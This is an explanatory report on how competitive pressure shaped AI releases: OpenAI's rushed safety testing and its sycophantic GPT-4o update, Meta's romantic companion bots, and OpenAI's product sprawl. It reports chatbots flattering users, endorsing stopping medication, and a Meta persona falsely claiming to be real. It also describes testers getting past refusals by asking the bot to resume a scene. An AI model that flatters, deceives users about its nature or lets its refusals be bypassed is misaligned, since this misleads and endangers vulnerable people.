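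In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time more generally, from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testing took six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. It also quotes a current tester who called the practice "reckless". Windows Central also carried the story, but all three outlets relied on the same Financial Times report.

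Six months is probably too strict a standard, because GPT-4 was far stronger than OpenAI's earlier models and its testers had fewer ready-made methods. In response to the report, OpenAI said that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation saves time when testers know what they are looking for, but it helps less with faults that nobody has thought to test for, which people tend to find by using a model for a while.

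The Decoder describes two more specific criticisms from the report. One was that OpenAI sometimes tested checkpoints, intermediate versions of a model that engineers later changed. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. The other concerned fine-tuning, in which testers train a model further on specialised material to see how much it could help a determined attacker. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after such training, but had published no equivalent result for its newer models. The company replied that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it follows best practice.

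One of the models at issue was o3. In the system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, OpenAI reported that neither reached the "high" threshold in any of the three categories it tracked. This is somewhat reassuring, but the testers' complaint was that they had too little time to assess the models.

OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework's categories in mid-April. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Another researcher outside the company thought the change reasonable. The removal probably made no difference to the update that followed ten days later, because OpenAI applied its tests for catastrophic risk to potential frontier models, and the update adjusted a model already in use.

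### How users' ratings produced a flatterer

The fullest account of that update is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem dated 2 May. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong.

To make an update, OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a question, the training system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. The score is a weighted combination of several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers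 that agree with them.

A made-up example shows how such a signal can change which answer training favours. Suppose a user describes a bad business idea, and the model writes one honest answer and one flattering answer. The main reward signal gives the honest answer 8 points and the flattering one 5, while users' ratings give them 4 and 9. If users' ratings have a weight of *w* and the main signal has a weight of 1 − *w*, the honest answer scores 8(1 − *w*) + 4*w*, or 8 − 4*w*. The flattering answer scores 5(1 − *w*) + 9*w*, or 5 + 4*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 0.375, so training favours the honest answer below that weight and the flattering one above it.

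The update also included changes to the use of memory and more recent data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but that together the changes may have weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the example, suppose that each of three changes has the same effect as adding 0.13 to *w*, starting from zero. Any one of them would pass a test for flattery, but together they bring *w* to 0.39, which is enough for the flattering answer to win.

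OpenAI had relied on users' preferences long before April. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, by the blogger ziyunli, quotes a Wall Street Journal article on how the company trained GPT-4o with people's choices between pairs of answers. Early versions trained heavily this way hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked the model, so engineers kept using the method for later updates. Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. If the Journal is right, OpenAI knew about the danger in general terms before it added the thumbs-up signal.

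### The decision to release version HH

The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI handled the update. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously.

Engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare its results with the existing version's. Users preferred a version known internally as HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

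HH also had to go through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

According to OpenAI's post-mortem, the update generally did well in offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions without real users, and in A/B tests. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users who tried it had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

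The two accounts differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both statements could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal test results. Even so, OpenAI's wording makes the warning sound vaguer than it was.

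Willison (2025) thought the biggest failure was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. The A/B results deserved less weight than they got because they were not an independent check on the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval and then took their approval as a sign that the training had worked, so a more flattering model would do better in both training and testing.

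An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. In an A/B test with 100,000 participants, that would be about 70 people. Even if a new version were dangerous for all 70, their ratings would barely change the average, and some of them might rate it highly.

OpenAI needed a separate test for sycophancy in its release process but did not have one. It was working on one, but Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI's published rules for its models also prohibited sycophancy. Its safety tests could block a release, but they mostly concerned malicious users trying to do direct harm. Like Google's reviewers before Bard's release, the people who had noticed the problem could advise against the launch but not stop it.

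### The withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one asked whether a café for soggy cereal was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites reports of more worrying answers, in which ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication and told another user, who described hearing radio signals through the walls, that it was proud of them.

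On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The update had been fully available for only three days before the withdrawal began, but about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

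The restored version, GG, dated from late March and was also too flattering. Altman had acknowledged on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic and annoying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to restore an even earlier version because GG was better at mathematics, science and programming. OpenAI made this trade-off deliberately, and it lasted longer than the mistake with HH because GG was again the version most people used.

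Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases are a reason to look at GPT-4o's behaviour over months, not only during the weekend when users joked about it. They do not show what the April update did. Raine, for example, died two weeks before its release, and people in a crisis may turn to a chatbot because they are already ill.

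### What OpenAI promised to change

In its post-mortem, OpenAI undertook to:

- treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality, as grounds to block a launch, even when the evidence is hard to quantify and A/B tests look good;
- add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its other offline and A/B tests;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- add an "alpha" phase in some cases, in which users who opt in try a model before its launch;
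- check more thoroughly whether models follow its published rules on behaviour;
- announce even small updates, with an explanation of known limitations.

Outsiders can check some of these promises more easily than others. Anyone can read an announcement, but the public may never learn of a launch that OpenAI blocks. The promise of an alpha phase applied only "in some cases", so OpenAI could skip the phase for a particular release without breaking the promise. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

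OpenAI seems to have kept its promise to test for sycophancy. Its system card for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, reported that GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o on such a test. In October, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. These results do not show whether a tester's doubts could now stop the launch of a model whose measurements looked good.

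### Code Orange and the count of daily users

GPT-5 was safer, but some users found it cold and said they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to the company's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set several goals, including 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

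The 5% target was small for a product whose weekly users had risen from about 500 million to 800 million since the spring, so the urgent message suggests that managers feared growth was stalling. They had some reason to. ChatGPT missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The name "Code Orange" is weaker evidence of this fear. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that OpenAI had made such declarations before its code red of December 2025 and described them as a way to focus staff on one topic.

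Turley's message is good evidence that by October a senior manager saw the safer model as a commercial problem. The message as reported contained no instruction to weaken a safeguard, and staff could have made ChatGPT more appealing in other ways. The same month, Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT act more like a friend again.

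The message came almost six months after OpenAI released HH, so it cannot explain that release. OpenAI explained its decision in technical and procedural terms and did not mention rivals. The competitive explanation is an inference from the commercial setting Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe. OpenAI needed growth to justify its valuation and attract billions of dollars from investors, its managers tracked how often people returned, and users returned to HH more often.

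The evidence that OpenAI cared about return rates is strong. Turley told the Times that in early 2023 the company hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT, which some colleagues found controversial. It is harder to show that competition was the reason, because a company with no rivals would also want its customers to come back every day and might choose a model by the same measure.

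OpenAI also had little to lose by taking another week to find out what bothered the Model Behavior team. Users already had GG, the company expected the update to be fairly subtle, and neither account mentions a rival's launch or a deadline. On this evidence, OpenAI did not rush the April update the way it had rushed GPT-4o's original launch. Competition may have influenced which results the company counted as success, but HH could win on those results even if nobody was rushing.

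OpenAI's own research gave it a reason to distrust the return rate. In autumn 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 others for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused this, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Either way, a count of returning users does not show whether daily use is rising because ChatGPT has become more helpful or because vulnerable people are depending on it more.

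OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, restored it for paying subscribers after they protested, and announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model on 13 February. Some users were distressed and complained that GPT-5.2, which had more guardrails against emotional attachment, was no substitute. But the decision put little of OpenAI's growth at risk, because only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people.

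## Meta's companion chatbots

Meta designed some of its chatbots as companions. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly pressed managers to move faster because he regretted reacting late to two earlier rivals. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," he told them, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025).

The Journal attributes these words to "employees familiar with his remarks", who may have heard them directly or from colleagues. It dates them to autumn 2024, when Zuckerberg was criticising managers for being slow to make the bots more humanlike. He wanted to know why a bot couldn't draw on a user's profile, send the first message or join a video call, and why the limits on conversation had to be so strict. A letter to Meta from state attorneys general (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025) repeats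 the remark but does not independently confirm it.

Other evidence makes the remark believable. At a company meeting in January 2025, Zuckerberg urged employees not to repeat the mistake of dismissing TikTok-style videos as not "social" enough. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, a Reuters investigation (Horwitz, 2025), cites two people who said Zuckerberg scolded product managers in 2024 for moving too cautiously on companions. But Horwitz also wrote the Journal's article, so the two reports may share some sources.

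### The product

In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, Zuckerberg announced a generative AI product group that would develop "personas" for Meta's apps (Prakash, 2023). That autumn Meta introduced 28 characters, many linked to celebrities, and deleted them less than a year later. It kept a general assistant, Meta AI, in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and let users build their own companions from templates. It also paid actors and other celebrities to let Meta AI use their voices, and some received seven-figure sums.

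Product staff tried to get people to use the chatbots for planning holidays or help with history homework. According to people familiar with the work, users mostly wanted companionship, often romantic. In April 2025 the Journal described the bots as a top priority for Zuckerberg but not yet hugely popular among Meta's three billion users.

### The exception for romantic role-play

Meta's first chatbot rules were strict, understandably for a company that sells advertising and admits users from the age of 13. At the 2023 Defcon hacker conference, contestants tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's was much harder to provoke than its rivals', but also duller. Product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset that the team was being too cautious. Meta kept its ban on explicit content but made an exception for romantic role-play.

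Staff warned that adults could role-play with sexualised characters presented as minors, and that minors could reach bots that would engage in sexual role-play. One employee wrote that the effects on mental health were largely unknown and that Meta should not test these abilities on young people. Another noted that in Meta's red-teaming the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts", even if the tester claimed to be 13.

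Zuckerberg's wishes ruled out a ban on romance, so safety staff asked for narrower limits. He first vetoed a proposal to restrict companionship bots to older teenagers, according to the Journal. Late in 2024, after more senior executives joined the effort, he agreed to bar registered teen accounts from user-created bots. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards.

Meta made the exception for romance about a year before the Snapchat remark, so the remark is not direct evidence of Meta's reasons for the exception. Zuckerberg may have had the same fear in 2023, but the complaint that reached staff then was that the bots were too cautious. He approved one of the limits on teenagers soon after the remark.

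Starting in January 2025, the Journal held hundreds of test conversations with the bots. Meta AI engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, sometimes in celebrities' voices, although Meta had assured the celebrities that it would prevent this. The bot often refused at first, but testers could regularly get past that by asking it to return to the previous scene. Meta called the testing manipulative and the scenario "hypothetical". Meta had a point, because the tests showed what the bot would do but didn't measure how often teenagers ask for it. However, Meta's own testers had reached much the same result as the Journal.

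### The written standards

In August 2025 Reuters obtained an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable in building and training the company's chatbots. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters story, quotes a rule that allowed bots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but the standards prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it.

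Meta's standards classed a romantic reply to a child as acceptable, so any later tester who checked such a reply against them would have had to pass it. Eight more weeks of testing would only have confirmed that the bot was behaving as the company allowed.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Several departments had approved the document, though mistakes can survive in one of that length. In March 2024, Meta employees were already writing to each other about "Romance AI chatbots" for users under 18.

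Meta kept the provisions that allowed romantic role-play with adults, and the standards did not stop bots from claiming to be real. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had suffered a stroke and become confused, set out to visit "Big sis Billie", a persona created by Meta. The chatbot had repeatedly told him it was real and had given him an address in New York. He fell on the way to the train and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death. Four months after he died, Horwitz found the same persona still flirting with users and suggesting meetings.

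### The emails in the New Mexico case

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, obtained internal Meta messages through discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial. The state's lawyers filed some of them in court, and these became public in January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the filed messages.

In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, who led Meta's child safety policy, wrote that creating romantic under-18 characters for adults was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, feared that sexual conversation might become teenagers' main use of the companions and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that. In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that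 the generative AI group's leaders had resisted, "stating Mark decision".

Zuckerberg wrote none of these messages. In one from February 2024, an employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least the younger teenagers and to stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance. According to a summary of a meeting that month, he wanted fewer restrictions than staff had proposed and a public message about choice and "non-censorship". Stone relied on the first document and New Mexico on the second. The two accounts are compatible, since Zuckerberg could have wanted some limits but fewer than his safety staff did.

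In Daring Fireball's *Meta's Response to Reuters Report on 'Romance AI Chatbots' for Teenagers* (2026), John Gruber cites a friend who has spent a career working in a large company. The friend warns that when a manager says the chief executive decided something, the chief executive may not have done so. The same caution applies to the Defcon episode, because staff heard of Zuckerberg's displeasure from product managers.

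If Stone's defence is accurate and Zuckerberg gave those instructions in February 2024, Meta had still not carried them out a year later, when the Journal found explicit role-play on teenagers' accounts and sexualised young characters available to adults.

### Limits on teenagers' access

After the Journal presented its findings, Meta blocked sexual role-play with Meta AI on accounts registered to minors. After the Reuters report in August 2025, Meta limited teenagers to characters for education and creativity, one of several steps a spokesperson called "interim changes" (The Decoder, 2025). In October, Meta announced parental controls for its chatbots.

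In January 2026 Meta stopped teenagers from using AI characters while it built a new version. According to Particle.news' *Meta Halts Teen Access to AI Characters*, the ban applied worldwide and covered users whom Meta's age-prediction system classified as teenagers, but they could still use the general assistant. In July Meta began alerting parents whose children discuss suicide or self-harm with the assistant (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta AI adds additional safety measures*). Since October, parents have been able to see the topics of a child's chats in the Meta AI app, but not the conversations themselves.

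Safety staff had argued for parental controls by March 2024, at least a year and a half before Meta accepted their advice. The January ban came days before the emails became public and shortly before New Mexico's trial, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the ban. The earlier changes are easier to explain, because Meta made them after reporters showed it their findings.

### Inquiries and court cases

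On 15 August 2025, Senator Josh Hawley told Meta to preserve its records for a congressional investigation, in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*. The next month, Senator Ed Markey repeated his 2023 request that Meta keep minors away from its chatbots, which he had made with a warning that the company was "rushing out a product prematurely" (Markey, 2025). That month, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, also ordered Meta and several other companies to explain how they assess and limit the effects of companion chatbots on children. Such an order does not accuse a company of breaking the law.

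Meta's largest payments come from older claims about social media. In 2023, before Meta's users could build companions, 29 states sued the company over Facebook and Instagram features that the states said were addictive to children. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Meta settled in August 2026, soon after the trial began. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) put the guaranteed payments at $12 billion. Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to changes including limits on teenagers' daily use and night-time access.

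Meta owes another $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, accept equivalent limits and comparable payments. Meta must then also tighten its own time limits, so it faces the strictest terms only if its competitors do too. A teenager whom Instagram locks out at night can open TikTok instead, so Meta has less to lose from a limit that applies to both. Meta (2026) made this argument itself and called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures.

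New Mexico went to trial separately, and a jury found that Meta had violated consumer protection law (Bloomberg Law, *New Mexico AG Slams Meta's Threat to Exit Over Age Verification*, 2026). In August 2026 a court ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health (Mills, *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits*, 2026). The emails about chatbots came out through this case, but its central allegation was that Meta had failed to stop sexual material and propositions from reaching children on Facebook and Instagram. The verdict therefore doesn't establish that the companions were unlawful, and neither does the settlement with the other states.

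State officials have since turned to chatbots. On the day of the settlement, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, 2026). Eight states sued OpenAI in October. In November, West Virginia sued Snap, alleging that it had released its My AI chatbot to minors in 2023 after only brief testing (Bot Mutiny, *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot*, 2026).

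### Was there a market to miss?

Zuckerberg compared companions with two markets that Meta had entered late, but the company survived both late starts. It copied Snapchat's disappearing "Stories" in 2016 and TikTok's short videos in 2020, and its revenue in 2025 was $201 billion. Meta might have done the same with companions, letting smaller companies discover the problems before it built its own version.

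There was demand for AI companions. A Common Sense Media survey cited by Fortune (2025) found that more than 70% of teenagers had used them and that half used them regularly. But Character.AI, which specialized in chatbot characters, had not achieved success like TikTok's. It was in bankruptcy proceedings by October 2026, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company had faced a wrongful death lawsuit and investigations by several states, so its bankruptcy does not necessarily mean that customers had lost interest.

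The best argument for hurrying is that a companion may be harder to copy than a video format, because someone who has confided in one chatbot for years may not want to start again with another. This would justify entering the market early, but it is a poor reason to offer romance to 13-year-olds, whom Meta could have excluded while competing for adults.

Fear of missing out is not the only possible motive. Like OpenAI, Meta might have wanted a more engaging chatbot even without rivals, and Zuckerberg may have believed in the non-censorship principle recorded in the meeting summary. There is fairly good evidence that he feared missing out on the category, but weaker evidence that this fear led to the exception for romance.

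The exception did not save Meta any time, and no reported launch date depended on it. OpenAI's testers had wanted more days with GPT-4o before its release, but Meta's safety staff already knew what was wrong and needed the authority to change a rule. A delay would only have postponed the harm, because the exception would have applied whenever the bots came out. Parents could not object to the exception because Meta kept its standards internal and its public guide for parents did not mention romantic role-play. Meta deleted the passages about children within weeks of a reporter's questions, so publishing the standards might have protected teenagers sooner than another round of tests would have.

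## OpenAI's move into many product categories and its retreat

During 2025, OpenAI entered nearly every product category its rivals were in. In March 2026, one of its most senior executives told staff that some of these products had become distractions. OpenAI then closed several of them, but in September it launched more than twenty new products on a single day.

### Six categories and who followed whom

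A frontier lab can enter a new category quickly because its main model already has most of the abilities a new product needs. Engineers can make a research assistant by connecting the model to a search engine and letting it read for twenty minutes before answering, or a coding agent by giving it access to a programmer's files. Building the interface and safeguards costs far less than training the model did, so each new product looks cheap when managers consider it alone. Staying out of a category can also look risky, because a person who goes to a rival for research may start using the rival's chatbot for everything else.

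The table covers six product categories from December 2024 to September 2026. Each date is when a company announced that at least some customers could use its product. The table leaves out smaller firms, some of which launched earlier. Perplexity makes an AI search engine, and SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI.

| Category | First major entrant | Followers | Days after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
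| Research assistants | Google, Gemini Deep Research, 11 December 2024 | OpenAI, deep research, 2 February 2025 | 53 |
| | | Perplexity, Deep Research, 14 February 2025 | 65 |
| | | Anthropic, Research, 15 April 2025 | 125 |
| Coding agents | Anthropic, Claude Code, 24 February 2025 | OpenAI, Codex, 16 May 2025 | 81 |
| | | Google, Gemini CLI, 25 June 2025 | 121 |
| Web browsers | Perplexity, Comet, 9 July 2025 | Microsoft, Copilot Mode in Edge, 28 July 2025 | 19 |
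| | | OpenAI, Atlas, 21 October 2025 | 104 |
| AI video feeds | Meta, Vibes, 25 September 2025 | OpenAI, Sora app, 30 September 2025 | 5 |
| Health assistants | OpenAI, ChatGPT Health, 7 January 2026 | Anthropic, Claude for Healthcare, 11 January 2026 | 4 |
| Personal agents | SpaceXAI, Grok Bot, 11 August 2026 | Meta, Muse, 8 September 2026 | 28 |
| | | OpenAI, Dots, 29 September 2026 | 49 |

OpenAI is the only company in all six categories, and in five of them it came after a rival. The time between rival launches doesn't show how long the products took to build. OpenAI and Anthropic released health products four days apart, but OpenAI had been working with doctors on health questions for two years before it released ChatGPT Health, and Anthropic had already released a version of Claude for the life sciences in October 2025. Both companies probably wanted something to show at a large annual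 conference for healthcare investors, which opened in San Francisco on 12 January.

The five-day gap between the launches of Meta's video feed and OpenAI's is equally weak evidence that OpenAI rushed. OpenAI had been making video models since 2024, and TBPN Digest (2025) listed Sora 2 among its upcoming products on 22 September, three days before Meta released Vibes. Meta may just as well have hurried to launch before OpenAI, though only the dates suggest this.

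The followers had a head start in the slower categories too. Google had announced Jules, a coding agent available to selected testers, more than two months before Claude Code appeared. OpenAI released a simpler version of Codex a month before the one in the table. On the day Perplexity launched Comet, the press was already reporting that an OpenAI browser was weeks away. If those reports were right, OpenAI took longer over Atlas than it had planned rather than rushing the launch.

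Which personal agent came first depends on how the term is defined. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes an assistant that used its own computer to plan meals, buy ingredients and make slide decks. It came out in July 2025, almost thirteen months before Grok Bot. The newer agents differ mainly because they run all the time and can start work without a prompt. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), Grok Bot began as an internal prototype, so the company had been using it for some time before the launch. Meta's *Introducing Muse* calls Muse the first personal agent "built for everyone", which could be true even if both earlier products count as personal agents.

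Copying is easier to see in details that a company can change late, such as a product's name. Google, OpenAI and Perplexity all called their research assistants "deep research" within ten weeks of each other. OpenAI had trained a special version of its o3 model for the job, which must have taken a long time, but it could have chosen the name just before launch. A rival's launch can also persuade a company to finish a project it might otherwise have dropped. This can't be detected from launch dates, but it may be the main way mirrored launches draw companies into one category after another.

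### The products of 2025

In May 2025, OpenAI bought a hardware startup founded by Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design. On 29 September it began letting Americans buy from some online sellers without leaving ChatGPT. It released the Sora app the next day and Atlas three weeks after that.

Sora let people make short videos from written descriptions and scroll through other people's in a feed much like TikTok's. It reached the top of Apple's App Store. By March 2026 it had fallen to number 160 among free apps, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI shifts product focus to business, productivity tools*. Atlas was a web browser with ChatGPT built in.

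Altman defended this range of products as "a bet on a series of startups", as quoted in Calcalist's *“Code red”: OpenAI rethinks its all-things-AI strategy*. An investor who backs ten startups expects most of them to fail and one or two to pay for the rest. Codex was a success on that scale. Quartz reports that it had more than two million weekly users by March 2026, roughly four times as many as in January. By that reasoning, the Sora app's failure after a few months was normal, and OpenAI could not have known in advance which product would do well.

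Unlike separate startups, OpenAI's products shared the same chips, so a popular new product took chips from the others. When a separate startup suddenly needs more computing power, it has to find the money for it, and other startups carry on as before.

It is hard to say how far rivals drove OpenAI into these categories. The evidence of competitive pressure comes from internal documents in Bard's case, and from Zuckerberg's reported remark about Snapchat and TikTok in the case of Meta's companions. Nothing similar has come out about OpenAI's decisions to build Sora's feed, Atlas or the checkout. Fear of missing out is a reasonable guess, especially for Sora's feed, which resembled TikTok. Ambition is another, since OpenAI had hundreds of millions of weekly users and could expect some of them to try anything it made.

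### Computing power moved between teams

Current and former employees told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had often moved computing power between teams at the last minute, according to Calcalist. They described a confusing organisation in which the Sora team was in the research division even though it ran one of OpenAI's most prominent consumer products.

Training a model, testing it and answering users' requests all need the same kind of chip. A team that loses its chips halfway through an experiment has to wait or run a smaller experiment. Losing chips could limit safety testing even if nobody had moved a launch date, though the employees' reported complaints were about confusion and inefficiency.

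Video made the shortage worse. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day on videos for its users, and quotes an executive calling this "currently completely unsustainable". A year at that rate would cost about $5.5 billion, more than a quarter of the $20 billion OpenAI reported in revenue for 2025. The actual cost was probably lower, because the estimate came from outside the company and the app lost much of its audience, but even a third of $5.5 billion would have been a lot to spend on a product that brought in little. eWeek's *OpenAI Cleaned House and Threw Out Sora, Disney, and More* cites employees who said Sora was using up chips just as competition with Anthropic and Google was most intense.

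### The "side quests" meeting

In March 2026, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products as its chief executive of applications, told the whole staff, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," according to the Journal's report of 16 March. A side quest is an optional task in a video game, separate from the main story. Simo said OpenAI had to get productivity right, above all for businesses, and that Anthropic's success should serve as a "wake-up call". Altman and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, were deciding which projects to cut back.

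Reuters could not verify the Journal's report (*OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business*, 2026), but the report is stronger than most press accounts. The Journal had seen the text of Simo's remarks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*, and CNBC and The Information published their own reports. Simo was also speaking to colleagues, as Schillace was at Microsoft.

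Simo was also unusually direct about the pressure, naming a competitor, the customers at stake and the change OpenAI would make in response. Ramp's figures support her fear, since they show Anthropic overtaking OpenAI in business customers the following month. OpenAI was therefore responding to real competitive pressure, whereas the case that it acted from fear of missing out in 2025 rests on what the products looked like.

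Simo also told staff that OpenAI was "very much acting as if it's a code red", but doubted the value of declaring codes for everything. She had some reason for doubt, since Altman had postponed several projects under the code red of December 2025, yet Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* observed that new launches seemed to have continued at the same pace. It listed Sora, Atlas, shopping, ChatGPT Health, Ive's devices and a sexually explicit "adult mode" among the side quests, and noted that OpenAI still intended to release the adult mode.

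### What OpenAI closed

According to a later newsletter from The Information, the publication had reported about two weeks before the Journal's story that OpenAI was giving up its plan to sell goods directly inside ChatGPT. On 24 March OpenAI confirmed that it would help people look at products but leave purchases to others. Handling payments also means dealing with refunds, fraud checks and stock levels, problems that a better language model does little to solve.

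OpenAI announced the end of Sora on the same day. When Simo spoke, the company still planned to bring video into ChatGPT, but within about a week it had dropped that plan too. Particle.news' *OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown Unravels Disney Deal as Company Refocuses on AI Agents* gives 26 April as the closing date for the app and 24 September for the API, which other companies' software used to access the model. Businesses that had built on Sora had six months to find a replacement.

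Disney had agreed to license characters including Mickey Mouse for use in Sora and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. The two companies wound down the partnership when OpenAI dropped Sora, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). A company that enters a category quickly and leaves after six months passes some of its losses on to its partners, who may be slower to sign next time.

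In a statement to Engadget (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*), OpenAI attributed Sora's closure to its need to focus and the growing demand for computing power, and said the research team would go on to simulate the physical world for robotics. Field (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, adds that people in the industry thought the model had fallen behind its competitors. According to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*, users had made unauthorised videos of public figures, celebrities' estates had complained, and closing Sora removed a whole class of copyright and safety risks before OpenAI sold shares to the public. The Journal, quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026), also linked the decision to a possible listing that year.

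These reasons reinforce each other, and it isn't possible to say how much each one mattered. Chips would have been scarce even without Anthropic, and OpenAI would probably have kept Sora if it had been profitable, whatever Anthropic did. But Anthropic showed OpenAI how else it could make money from the chips. A business that pays for a coding agent brings in far more revenue than a user watching free videos, and by March OpenAI knew it was losing such businesses.

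In July 2026, less than nine months after releasing the Atlas browser, OpenAI retired it, merged Codex into ChatGPT's desktop app and introduced an agent called ChatGPT Work, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch*.

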